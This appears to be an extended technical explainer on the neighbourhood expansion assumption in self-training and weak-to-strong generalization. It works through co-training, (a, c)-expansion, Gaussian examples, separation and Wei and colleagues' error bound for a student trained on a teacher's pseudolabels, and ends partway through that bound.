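# The neighbourhood expansion assumption: when a student trained on imperfect labels can be more accurate than its teacher

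## Training a student on an imperfect teacher's labels

Self-training is a machine-learning technique in which a new model learns from an earlier model's labels instead of human labels. It is attractive because correct labels are expensive, while unlabelled text and images are close to free. The earlier model makes mistakes, so some of its labels are wrong. Even so, the new model often ends up more accurate than the earlier one, which is odd because nothing in the training data shows which labels are wrong.

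The neighbourhood expansion assumption is a condition on the data under which one can prove that a student is more accurate than its teacher. It requires roughly that every small set of inputs have a comparatively large set of inputs similar to it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) used the assumption to analyse self-training with neural networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) adapted it to the case where the teacher labels only some of the inputs in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

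### A two-word rule for film reviews

Lang and colleagues use a deliberately crude example in which the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher is the model or rule whose outputs serve as training labels. Here it is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and abstains on every other review. (Assume that no review contains both words.) The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels, and they can be wrong. For example, a review that calls the film "an incredible burden" to watch is labelled positive. The student is any model trained on the pseudolabelled reviews.

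Practitioners use rules of this kind, usually many at a time, in what is called programmatic weak supervision. The teacher can also be a trained model that abstains when it is unsure. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, in which a classifier trained on a few correctly labelled examples assigns pseudolabels only where its score passes a threshold.

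Each input x has a correct label y(x), and the teacher either gives it a pseudolabel ỹ(x) or abstains. The covered inputs, S, are those the teacher labels, and the uncovered inputs, T, are those on which it abstains. Coverage is the probability that an input falls in S. A student f has a true error, the rate at which it disagrees with y, and a weak error, the rate at which it disagrees with ỹ. The goal is a low true error on S and T together, but training can minimize only the weak error on S, because only inputs in S have pseudolabels.

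These rates are nearly always conditional probabilities, that is, shares of some region and not of the whole population. For two labelling functions f and g and a region U,

err(f, g | U) = P( f(x) ≠ g(x) | x ∈ U ),

which is the probability that x lies in U and the two disagree, divided by the probability that x lies in U. The choice of region can change a number a great deal. Suppose that out of 1,000 reviews 50 are both negative and covered, and that the rule mislabels 10 of those 50. Mislabelled negative reviews are then 1 per cent of everything, but 20 per cent of the covered negative reviews. The 20 per cent is the figure that matters for a student, because it gives the mix of right and wrong labels that the student meets in that part of the data. Lang and colleagues write Sᵢ for the covered inputs of class i and αᵢ for the teacher's error rate there, which they assume to be below one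 half. Wei and colleagues write Pᵢ for the distribution of inputs within class i. Working class by class also keeps a teacher's good record on one class from hiding a bad record on another.

### Copying, correcting and filling in

A student that copies the rule exactly has a weak error of zero, the best possible score on the training objective. It makes the same mistakes as the rule on the covered reviews, so its true error there is the same. A weak error of zero gives no information about the student's error on the uncovered reviews, because they have no pseudolabels.

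A sufficiently flexible student may simply reproduce its teacher's errors. In a blog post on the work of Wei and colleagues, the Stanford AI Lab points out that retraining a network on its teacher's labels with no further constraint can bring the training loss to zero while leaving the boundary between the classes where the teacher put it. Amini and colleagues add pseudolabels in batches for a similar reason, because a classifier that pseudolabels everything at once performs no better after retraining than before.

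Trained students nevertheless do better than this, and in two separable ways. *Pseudolabel correction* occurs when the student's true error on the covered inputs is below the teacher's. *Coverage expansion* occurs when the student is accurate on inputs that the teacher never labelled. (The name is unfortunate. Coverage expansion is a result one observes in a student, whereas the expansion assumption is a property of the data.)

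Correction requires disagreement, but disagreement of the right kind. Take the 50 covered negative reviews again and suppose that the student departs from the rule on 10 of them. If those are the 10 that the rule got wrong, the student's true error is zero. If they are 10 of the 40 that the rule got right, its true error is 40 per cent, twice the rule's. With two classes the relation is exact:

true error = α − P(student disagrees and teacher is wrong) + P(student disagrees and teacher is right),

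with every probability conditional on the same region. A weak error of 20 per cent is therefore compatible with anything from a perfect student to one twice as bad as its teacher. Any theory of correction has to supply a reason why disagreements should fall mostly on the teacher's mistakes, and it has to do so without looking at the correct labels.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Lang and colleagues trace the observation that a student can beat its teacher back at least to work on model compression from 2006. Its current name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who wanted a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones, then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained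 on correct labels the student recovered. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

Burns and colleagues suggested that the gains arise because a pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to draw that out. They did not prove a theorem, and they noted that with unlimited data, plain fitting should lead the student to imitate its teacher perfectly. Much of the later theory uses simplified models. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derived conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*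 (2026) examines students with no more capacity than the teacher, which cannot copy it exactly because they see only finitely many pseudolabels.

### Why noise models and reweighting do not help

The theory of learning from noisy labels offers one possible explanation for how a student can be more accurate than its teacher. In its simplest model, class-conditional noise, each correct label flips independently with a probability that depends only on the class. If there are two classes and that probability is below one half, the correct label remains the most likely label at every input. With enough data, the flips then average out, so a student can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

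In the review example, the rule's errors are deterministic. It gives the "incredible burden" review a positive pseudolabel every time, so collecting more labels from the rule would not correct the error. For any given input, the probability of a wrong pseudolabel is either 0 or 1, and the best possible predictor of the pseudolabels is the rule itself, errors included. Burns and colleagues describe the errors of weak models as "instance-dependent", a term for noise whose rate varies from input to input. Lang and colleagues doubt that even this more flexible category is appropriate, because no random process produces the errors.

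Burns and colleagues ran small experiments with artificial teachers that separate the effect of a teacher's accuracy from the effect of the structure of its errors. In one, the teacher was a linear classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly. The student barely improved on it. When they replaced that teacher's labels with correct labels, some of them flipped at random to give the same overall accuracy, the student did far better than the labels it had trained on. In a more extreme test, they wrote the weak model's answer into each prompt, which made imitation trivial. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. These are toy settings, but in them the structure of the errors made most of the difference.

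Theory built for programmatic weak supervision does not fill the hole either, because most of it concerns how to merge several rules into one pseudolabel. Lang and colleagues work through an error bound that Fu and colleagues published in 2020. For a symmetric version of the two-word rule, where the classes are equally common and the rule covers and mislabels them equally often, the bound on the student's true error comes to

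P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T).

With α at 0.2, the factor 4α(1 − α) is 0.64, so the bound allows the student's error rate on covered reviews to be three times the rule's. The second term counts every uncovered review as an error, although random guessing would get half of them right. The bound is true, but a student could show both correction and coverage expansion without the bound reflecting either. Some earlier work instead assumed that the text of a review gives no information about the correct label beyond what the pseudolabel gives, which would make training a student pointless.

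A different standard tool for the uncovered reviews is reweighting, which statisticians often use when training data come from one population and the model will face another. They count each training example in proportion to how much more common it is in the second population than in the first. If long reviews are scarce in training and plentiful later, each long review in training counts for more. The method needs some training examples of every kind that will occur later, but it has none for the uncovered reviews. Every pseudolabelled review contains "incredible" or "horrible" and every uncovered review contains neither, so the ratio that defines the weights has a zero in its denominator throughout T. Changing how much each covered review counts does not supply labels for the uncovered ones.

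### Two students, one rule

What remains is the student itself. Lang and colleagues compare two students that learn from identical pseudolabels.

A bag-of-words classifier represents a review by how often each word occurs in it, ignoring order. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the review and uses the sign of the total to choose the label. Such a student can copy the rule perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. Its total for any uncovered review is then zero, which gives no information about the review's sentiment. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on real reviews, it matched the rule's accuracy on the covered ones and put every uncovered one in the same class. A penalty on large weights might have prevented this by spreading the weight over other words, so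 the training procedure matters as well as the type of model.

The other student is also a linear classifier, but its inputs are embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. No single number in the list records whether the word "incredible" occurs, so the classifier would have difficulty isolating that word even if doing so lowered its weak error. In the same experiments, this student did well on reviews that the rule did not label. It also beat the rule on covered negative reviews, but not reliably on covered positive ones.

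Suppose the teacher mislabels the review "Watching it was an incredible burden" as positive. Deleting "incredible" gives "Watching it was a burden", which has no pseudolabel. Adding "horrible" gives "Watching it was a horrible burden", which has the correct pseudolabel, negative. The three sentences mean much the same, so a student that is consistent, in the sense of giving similar inputs the same label, will label all three alike. It can match the wrong pseudolabel on the first only by contradicting the correct one on the third. If most mislabelled reviews have many correctly labelled reviews similar to them, copying the teacher's mistakes adds more weak error than it removes, so a student that minimises weak error will tend not to copy them. In this example, that student would also label the second sentence correctly, even though it has no pseudolabel.

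Expansion is an assumption about the data. It guarantees enough relatives that no sizeable group of mislabelled or unlabelled reviews is isolated from the rest of its class. Consistency is a property of the student, and it allows a label to spread from one relative to the next. With the bag-of-words student, expansion holds but consistency does not. The data contains the paraphrases whichever model is trained, but this student's output changes as soon as the one word is missing, so the paraphrases' labels never reach the mislabelled review.

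Consistency can also fail to correct the teacher's errors when expansion doesn't hold. If the mislabelled reviews all come from one fan forum with its own jargon and resemble only each other, a student could be perfectly consistent and still wrong about every one of them. The Stanford AI Lab makes the same point with pictures of dogs. If chains of similar pictures connect all the dogs, a perfectly consistent classifier must give them all the same label, but if the dogs fall into unconnected groups, it may give each group a different one. The classes must also be separated, because a chain of similar pictures from dogs to cats would force the same label on both. How well this works therefore depends on which inputs count as similar, and whoever wants the guarantee chooses that definition.

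## Choosing a neighbourhood and stating the condition

The expansion assumption comes from co-training, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, developed co-training with web pages in mind. A web page has two descriptions, or views: the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. Co-training fits one classifier to each view, and each classifier's predictions on unlabelled pages enlarge the other's training set.

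Suppose the task is to find the home pages of university faculty. The link classifier may learn from a few examples that a link reading "my advisor" probably leads to one. Every unlabelled page behind such a link then becomes a positive example for the text classifier. The text classifier may learn from those pages that "office hours" is a good sign of a faculty page, and so recognise faculty pages whose links are worded differently.

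None of this happens if the two classifiers are confident about exactly the same pages. The original analysis excluded that case by assuming that the views are independent given the label. For example, if you know that a page belongs to a faculty member, the link text tells you nothing more about the words on the page. The pages behind "my advisor" links are then a random sample of all faculty pages in terms of their wording, and a single round of training is enough. Real pages probably don't satisfy this assumption, since a physicist's page and the links to it will both tend to mention physics.

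### Expansion in place of independence

Six years later, Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Consider only the positive examples. Let S₁ be the values of the first view about which its classifier is confident, and S₂ the same for the second view. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for every choice of S₁ and S₂,

P(exactly one view confident) ≥ ε · min{ P(both confident), P(neither confident) }.

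Suppose both classifiers are confident on 10 per cent of faculty pages, neither is confident on 84 per cent, and exactly one is confident on the remaining 6 per cent. The minimum on the right-hand side of the inequality is then 10 per cent, so this pair of sets allows any ε up to 0.6. Since the inequality has to hold for every pair, ε can be no larger than the worst pair allows.

The algorithm starts from small confident sets and proceeds in rounds. In each round it collects the unlabelled examples that at least one classifier is confident about, treats them all as positive, and retrains both classifiers on them. After a fixed number of rounds it labels an example positive if either classifier is confident about it and negative otherwise.

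Expansion keeps the process from stalling. As long as the jointly confident region is no larger than the region where neither classifier is confident, the region where at least one is confident has at least 1 + ε times the probability of the jointly confident one. Retraining brings nearly all of it into both confident sets, so the jointly confident region grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round. Later the same inequality shrinks whatever is still outside. Balcan and colleagues prove that the error falls below any target τ after a number of rounds of order

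(1/ε) · log(1/τ) + 1/(ε · ρ),

where ρ is the probability of the initial confident region.

Expansion is therefore sufficient, given good enough learning algorithms on each view. It is also necessary "in some sense", as they put it, because confident sets that do not expand may never produce an example on which one classifier could help the other. The qualification is needed because the definition covers every pair of sets, and co-training could still succeed if a few pairs failed to expand but were unlikely to come up during training.

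One of their examples shows how much weaker this is than independence. Suppose the data in each view fall into many equally common clusters, and each positive cluster in one view occurs together with only three positive clusters in the other. Independence would require it to occur with all of them equally often. But a random graph in which every node has three links is an expander with high probability, so a label that starts in one cluster spreads to three clusters in the other view, then to the clusters linked to those, and eventually to the whole class. This takes several rounds, but practitioners already ran co-training over several rounds.

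In return, the classifiers must satisfy a strong assumption, that they are never "confident but wrong". Formally, each one learns from positive examples alone and errs only by failing to recognise a positive. For example, if the positives fill a rectangle, a classifier can label as positive only what falls inside the smallest rectangle around the examples seen so far. Expansion spreads wrong labels as well as right ones. To simulate this, Balcan and colleagues built a graph with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, gave each cluster three links, and let a fraction of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 of the links cross between the classes. Coverage of the positives grew exponentially, but after a delay the number of negatives mislabelled as positive did too. Overall accuracy rose and then fell.

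A student learning from an imperfect teacher faces errors from the start, so this assumption cannot be used here. The expansion condition, however, carries over well. Balcan and colleagues also give a slightly stronger version that is closer to its later form. If S₁ has probability at most one half, and S₂ contains at least a share 1 − ε of what occurs together with S₁, then S₂ must have at least 1 + ε times the probability of S₁. Replacing "occurs together with" with "resembles" removes the need for two views.

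### Transformation sets and neighbourhoods

A photograph or a film review usually has only one view. Wei and colleagues point out that an input and a randomly chosen neighbour can be treated as two views of the same thing. These two views are highly correlated, so assuming independence would be unrealistic, but expansion can still hold.

Their definition of a neighbour has two layers. Let 𝒯 be a set of data augmentations, meaning automatic edits such as cropping or recolouring an image, and let r be a small distance. The transformation set of an input x contains everything within r of some augmented version of x:

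B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ r for some T in 𝒯 }.

The neighbourhood of x contains every input whose transformation set overlaps that of x, and the neighbourhood of a set S is the union of the neighbourhoods of its members:

N(x) = { x′ : B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅ },  N(S) = ⋃ N(x) over all x in S.

Without augmentation, B(x) is a ball of radius r and N(x) is a ball of radius 2r.

Defining neighbours by overlapping transformation sets matches what consistency can guarantee. Suppose a student gives x the same label as every point of B(x), and does the same for x′. If some point z lies in both sets, then x and x′ must both have the label of z. The point z need not be an input that occurs in practice. It might be a slightly blurred image halfway between two photographs.

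### (a, c)-expansion

Recall that Pᵢ is the distribution of inputs within class i. Wei and colleagues say that Pᵢ satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a has

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · Pᵢ(V), 1 }.

The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if every class does. N(V) contains V, so the inequality always holds when c = 1, and the condition restricts the data only when c is greater than 1. With c = 3, for example, the neighbourhood of any set containing 5 per cent of a class must contain at least 15 per cent of that class.

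The film reviews from one fan forum, which resembled only each other, violate the condition. If they make up 5 per cent of the negative class and V is exactly those reviews, then N(V) contains no other reviews from the class. The condition therefore cannot hold for any c above 1 when a is 0.05 or more.

The cap at 1 is needed because no neighbourhood can hold more than the whole class. When c = 3, for example, a set with half of the class cannot triple, so the definition requires its neighbourhood to cover the whole class, up to a set of probability zero. That can be too much to expect, which is one reason for the size limit a. Another is that a proof may only need small sets to expand. When every input has a pseudolabel, Wei and colleagues only need expansion for sets no larger than the teacher's error rate on its worst class. When there are no pseudolabels, they need a = 1/2, but any c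 above 1 is enough.

A single factor c for all sets up to size a is a simplification. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) lets the factor depend on the size of the set, provided it doesn't fall as the set gets smaller, and treats this as equivalent to the (a, c) version. Small sets usually expand by a larger factor. When a d-dimensional cube grows from side l to side l + 1, its volume grows by a factor of ((l + 1)/l)ᵈ, which is very large for small l and close to 1 for large l.

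### A Gaussian class, worked through

The expansion factor is easy to calculate when a class follows a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction. Each coordinate then has standard deviation 1/√d, while a typical point lies at a distance of about 1 from the mean. With no augmentation and r = 1/(2√d), a neighbourhood is a ball of radius 1/√d, which equals one coordinate's standard deviation.

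It seems hard to check every possible set V. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the difficulty, because it identifies the worst one. Among all sets of probability p, the set that gains least from a given amount of thickening is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the direction perpendicular to that boundary matters for a half-space, and along it the distribution is an ordinary bell curve. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A half-space of probability p has its boundary at Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean. Thickening it by one standard deviation moves the boundary to Φ⁻¹(p) + 1, so its probability becomes

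Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1).

Tripling the radius replaces the 1 by 3.

| Probability of the half-space | Radius of one standard deviation | Radius of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 (1.7 times) | 0.999 (2.0 times) |
| 0.16 | 0.50 (3.1 times) | 0.98 (6.1 times) |
| 0.1 | 0.39 (3.9 times) | 0.96 (9.6 times) |
| 0.01 | 0.09 (9.2 times) | 0.75 (75 times) |

The growth factor falls as p rises, so the largest permitted set determines c. At a = 0.5 and the smaller radius, the factor is about 1.68, which Wei and colleagues round down to claim (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. At the larger radius they claim (0.16, 6)-expansion, where 0.16 is just under one sixth. With c = 6, the cap means that any set larger than one sixth of the class would need a neighbourhood of probability 1, which a Gaussian half-space never reaches at a finite radius.

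The same formula shows how much the size limit can matter. Suppose a class consists of two equally common Gaussian clumps, far apart. A set that holds a tenth of the class and sits inside one clump is a fifth of that clump. At the smaller radius, it grows to 56 per cent of the clump, or 28 per cent of the class. A set of the same size spread over both clumps grows more. The class therefore has (0.1, 2.8)-expansion. At a = 0.5, however, no c above 1 is possible, because one entire clump is half of the class and does not grow at all. Expansion with a small a thus rules out small unconnected pieces in a class but allows large ones.

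Isoperimetry also gives a general bound through the Cheeger constant h, which measures how hard it is to cut a distribution in two. It is the smallest rate at which a set with at most half of the probability can gain probability as it is thickened, per unit of distance and relative to the set's own probability. The set's probability therefore grows at least exponentially, so thickening by a distance s multiplies it by at least e^(hs), as long as the thickened set still has at most half of the probability. A dumb-bell-shaped distribution has a small h, because cutting it at the bar leaves two large sets with almost no boundary between them.

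The argument works only while the growing set has at most half of the probability, so sets near one half need care. For the Gaussian class with the smaller radius, hs is about 0.8 and e^(hs) is about 2.2. A half-space of probability 0.16 expands by a factor of 3.1, well above 2.2, but one that starts at 0.5 expands by a factor of only 1.7.

### Why a training set does not expand

The condition applies to the population distribution from which inputs are drawn, and it fails on any realistic training set. Two independent draws from the Gaussian class are typically about √2 apart. With 100 dimensions, the smaller neighbourhood radius is 0.1 and the chance that two draws are neighbours is below one in 10⁹⁰, so no realistic training set will contain such a pair. If we treat the training set itself as the distribution, each input is its own only neighbour, N(V) adds nothing to V, and the expansion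 factor is exactly 1.

A set containing a tenth of the class grows to 39 per cent, even though each point has a neighbourhood of negligible probability, because the set contains a vast number of points whose neighbourhoods cover different regions. In high dimensions, much of the probability lies within one coordinate's standard deviation of any flat boundary through the middle of the class. A finite sample leaves nearly all of that space empty.

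A method that passes labels directly from one training input to the next therefore does not benefit from population expansion. It needs neighbours that are in the training data, and the sample size required for that grows exponentially with the dimension. Lang and colleagues make the same distinction for text, where a collection of reviews may contain no two that paraphrase each other, although the population of possible reviews contains many such pairs. A trained student can benefit from population expansion because it is a function defined on every possible input. If it is consistent across the population, a label can spread through inputs that were never sampled.

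### Curved classes

Photographs of dogs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so Wei and colleagues extend the example to classes that a smooth map generates from a Gaussian. Each data point is x = Q(z), where z is a hidden vector drawn from the d-dimensional Gaussian above and Q maps it into a space with more dimensions, such as the space of all pixel values. The map can bend and stretch, but for some constant κ, it must change the distance between any two points by a factor between 1/κ and κ. Such a map is called κ-bi-Lipschitz.

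With a neighbourhood radius of κ/√d, Gaussian neighbours are also neighbours in the data, because any two hidden vectors within 1/√d of each other produce inputs within κ/√d of each other. For any set V of inputs, the set of hidden vectors that produce V expands, by the Gaussian calculation, so V expands too. The class therefore has (0.5, 1.5)-expansion again, whatever the number of pixels.

This proof uses only the upper limit on stretching. The lower limit keeps the neighbourhoods small compared with the data. Without it, one could shrink the whole class into a single ball, and expansion would hold trivially. Typical inputs have a size of at least about 1/κ, so the radius is small relative to them as long as κ is well below d^(1/4). For 10,000 hidden dimensions, that means well below 10. The example is much richer than a Gaussian, but the limit on κ is still restrictive, and a smooth map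 with finite stretching cannot split a class into separate pieces.

### Separation and the choice of radius

So far nothing has prevented the neighbourhoods from being as large as one likes. The second condition, separation, does. Wei and colleagues let μ bound the probability of inputs that have a point of another class in their transformation set:

P( some x′ in B(x) has y(x′) ≠ y(x) ) ≤ μ.

Two neighbours outside this set must belong to the same class, because each has the same correct label as the point where their transformation sets overlap. So when μ is small, few pairs of neighbours belong to different classes.

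This is weaker than the usual idea that classes form tight clusters. Put two Gaussian classes side by side in 10,000 dimensions, with means six coordinate standard deviations apart, a distance of 0.06. Two draws from the same class are about 1.414 apart, and two draws from different classes about 1.415. No method that groups training inputs by distance could use such a difference, yet the classes hardly overlap. Wei and colleagues show that μ is tiny in high dimensions once the means are a suitable multiple of √(log d) standard deviations apart. (Gaussians always overlap a little, so they take the correct label at each point to be the more likely class.)

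The radius has to satisfy both conditions. In this two-class example, the boundary lies three standard deviations from each class mean, and an input counts towards μ if its distance from the boundary is at most half the neighbourhood radius. The growth factors below do not account for the slight overlap between the classes.

| Neighbourhood radius, in standard deviations | Growth of a set with 0.16 of its class | μ |
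|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 times | 0.6 per cent |
| 2 | 5.3 times | 2.3 per cent |
| 3 | 6.1 times | 6.7 per cent |
| 4 | 6.2 times | 15.9 per cent |

Increasing the radius from one standard deviation to two increases expansion a good deal, with a modest loss of separation. Increasing it from three to four adds almost no expansion, because the neighbourhood already contains nearly the whole class, while μ more than doubles. The error bounds that use these conditions improve as c rises and worsen as μ rises, so the best radius is somewhere in between and depends on the gap between the classes. With means ten standard deviations apart, a radius of three would give a μ of only about 0.02 per cent.

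A larger neighbourhood increases expansion but makes it harder for the student to be consistent, so the choice has to balance the two. If N(x) contains only x, every student is perfectly consistent, but nothing expands. If N(x) contains every input of the same class as x, expansion is as large as it can be and the classes are perfectly separated. But a student that is consistent on such neighbourhoods has already sorted the inputs into their correct classes, with only the names of the classes left to determine, so assuming consistency means assuming most of what the student has to learn. A useful neighbourhood lies between these extremes. It links each input to others close enough that ordinary training can make the student consistent across the links, and it has enough links to produce expansion.

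### Distances, augmentations, embeddings and paraphrases

Lang and colleagues state that their results work with any definition of the neighbourhood N that is symmetric, meaning that if x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′. They also skip transformation sets and ask directly how often a student gives an input and its neighbours the same label.

Balls in pixel space are the easiest neighbourhoods to analyse, and Wei and colleagues used them when they looked for expansion in computer-generated images. But pixel distance tracks meaning poorly. Moving a picture of a striped shirt sideways by a few pixels changes a large share of the pixel values, even though the shirt is the same. A handwritten 3 becomes an 8 when two small gaps are closed, which changes few pixels. A radius large enough to link the two shirt pictures would probably also link the 3 and the 8.

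Augmentations let a person add what they know about a task. If a crop or a change of colour never alters the correct label, then linking an image with its crops and recolourings doesn't reduce separation, and it can connect images that are far apart in pixel space. More aggressive augmentation has been observed to produce better representations, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be because it enlarges the neighbourhoods and so raises c. That explanation holds μ fixed, which is only reasonable until the augmentation starts to change correct labels. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, and a tight enough crop of a dog on a lawn shows only grass. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on which labels are being predicted. Recolouring doesn't affect whether an image shows a dog or a boat, but it can make ripe fruit look unripe.

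Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in pixel values. Changing one word might replace "film" with "movie" or "good" with "bad", and counting changed words does not distinguish these cases. Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to measure distance between embeddings, so that the neighbours of x are the inputs with ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ r for some pretrained network φ. This is convenient when the student is a linear classifier on the same embeddings, as the SentenceBERT student was. Such a student is consistent at every input whose embedding lies more than r from its decision boundary, so its consistency is simple to assess. But the neighbourhood is then only as good as the embedding. If φ places "I would recommend it" close to "I would not recommend it", inputs from different classes will be linked even at a small radius.

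The other option is to count fluent paraphrases as neighbours. Lang and colleagues did this in their experiments, using a pretrained paraphrase model to generate them. Rewording links reviews that the two-word rule labels to reviews that it skips, so Lang and colleagues measure expansion between these regions as well as from a small set to its whole class.

The size of a paraphrase neighbourhood depends on the model that generates it and how freely that model may reword, rather than on a tunable radius. A model that only swaps synonyms will give small neighbourhoods and little expansion. A model that rewords more freely may turn "an incredible burden" into "an incredible experience" and so link a negative review to a positive one. Paraphrasing can also be asymmetric, since a model may readily condense a long review into one sentence but almost never produce the long review from that sentence.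 To keep the neighbour relation symmetric, two texts must count as neighbours if the model can produce either one from the other.

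## Bounding the student's error when every input has a pseudolabel

If the teacher labels every input, the student can improve on it only by correcting pseudolabels. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the student's remaining errors. Their proof counts the student's disagreements with the teacher, and the count is easiest to follow on a class small enough to list.

### A hundred points, ten mistakes

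A class consists of 100 equally likely points. The teacher labels 90 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly. Each of the 10 mislabelled points has five neighbours that no other mislabelled point has, and the teacher labels all five correctly. The other 40 points have no neighbours. The student is perfectly consistent, so it gives each mislabelled point the same label as its five neighbours. It agrees with the teacher on the 40 isolated points.

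Suppose the student copies k of the teacher's mistakes. Consistency then forces it to mislabel the 5k neighbours of those mistakes, where the teacher is right. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 10 − k mistakes that it corrects. The number of disagreements is

(10 − k) + 5k = 10 + 4k.

A consistent student that copies none of the teacher's mistakes disagrees with the teacher on 10 points, while one that copies all of them disagrees on 50. The consistent student with the lowest weak error therefore has no true errors.

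If each mistake has m correctly labelled neighbours instead of five, the count becomes 10 + (m − 1)k. With m = 1, the count is 10 for every k. A perfect student then has the same weak error as one that copies all ten mistakes and mislabels 20 points, so training doesn't favour either one. With m = 0, the count is 10 − k, which is lowest when the student copies all ten mistakes.

The neighbours also have to be distinct. If all ten mistakes had the same five neighbours, a consistent student would have to give all 15 points one label. The wrong label would disagree with 5 pseudolabels and the correct one with 10, so the student with the lowest weak error would get all 15 points wrong. Each mistake would still have five correctly labelled neighbours, but the ten mistakes together would also have only five. Expansion therefore has to be a condition on sets of inputs, not on single inputs.

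### The assumption and the objective

Let M be the set of inputs that the teacher mislabels and e the probability of M, which is the teacher's overall error. Let ā be the teacher's error on its worst class. Wei and colleagues assume that ā is below 1/3 and that the data satisfy (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ above 3. Their bounds use the smaller of two numbers,

c = min{ c̄, 1/ā },

which is also above 3. (Lang and colleagues note that adapting the result directly to a teacher that abstains would require it to label at least two thirds of the inputs.)

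A more accurate teacher lowers the bound on the student's error in two ways. It makes fewer mistakes, and the sets that have to expand are smaller, so they usually grow by a larger factor. In the Gaussian class from the previous section, with a neighbourhood radius of one standard deviation, the bound could use c = 3.9 for a teacher with an error of 0.10 and c = 9.2 for one with an error of 0.01.

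The student f minimises a weighted sum of its weak error and its consistency loss R(f), the probability of inputs x at which f gives some point of B(x) a different label from x:

L(f) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · err(f, ỹ) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(f) − e.

The last term, the teacher's error, is unknown, but it is the same for every student, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Training depends on the weight of consistency relative to weak error, which is 2c/(c + 1). This ratio stays between 1.5 and 2 for every c above 3, so a rough idea of c is enough to set it. Both err(f, ỹ) and R(f) are population quantities, which the next section estimates from finite data.

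Wei and colleagues' Lemma 4.2 states that, under the assumption, every classifier f satisfies

err(f, y) ≤ L(f).

The left-hand side is the student's true error, which we can't measure without correct labels. On the right-hand side, only e requires correct labels, and we can estimate it from a small labelled sample. Suppose c = 6, e = 0.10, and a trained student has a weak error of 0.11 and a consistency loss of 0.01. Its true error is then at most 1.4 × 0.11 + 2.4 × 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.078. Each additional percentage point of inconsistency would add 2.4 percentage points to the bound.

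The lemma also applies to a student that copies the teacher exactly. Its weak error is 0 and its true error is e, so the inequality becomes e ≤ 2c/(c − 1) · R(f) − e, or

R(f) ≥ (1 − 1/c) · e.

With c = 6 and e = 0.10, an exact copy of the teacher must be inconsistent on at least 8.3 per cent of inputs. If it were inconsistent on only 2 per cent, the data could not satisfy the assumption with those values.

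The lemma does not depend on the student's architecture, so it covers deep networks as well as linear classifiers. The Stanford AI Lab counts this generality among the result's main advantages. It also makes the framework easy to apply in other settings. *COSMOS* (2026), for example, adopts expansion and consistency conditions to analyse federated learning, in which separate clients train models without pooling their data. The clients and server in its system communicate only through pseudolabels.

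### The bound for the best student

Training looks for the classifier with the lowest L(f). To see how low that is, consider the correct labelling y as a possible student. It disagrees with the teacher exactly on the teacher's mistakes, so its weak error is e. By the separation condition, its consistency loss is at most μ. Therefore

L(y) ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ − e = 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

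A minimiser f̂ has L(f̂) ≤ L(y), and by the lemma its true error is at most L(f̂). This gives Theorem 4.3:

err(f̂, y) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

The argument still works if training only gets close to the minimum of L(f). Stopping 0.01 above it raises the bound on the true error by at most 0.01. However, the available students must include the correct labelling, or at least a student that does about as well on the objective. If the network cannot represent anything close to y, the minimum might be much higher.

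For a teacher with an error of 0.10 in every class and μ = 0.001, the weights and the bound are as follows.

| c | Weight on weak error | Weight on consistency loss | Bound on the student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (excluded) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2.22 | 0.024 |

With c = 6, the bound is 0.4 × 0.10 + 2.4 × 0.001 = 0.0424, so the student makes fewer than half as many errors as its teacher. With c = 3, the factor 2/(c − 1) is 1 and the bound is the teacher's error plus 3μ, which is why the assumption sets the threshold at 3. A student trained on data with c = 3 might still correct many pseudolabels, but this theorem would not show it.

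A c above 3 isn't sufficient for the bound to be below e, because μ also counts. Rearranging the theorem shows that it guarantees an improvement only if

μ < (c − 3)/(2c) · e.

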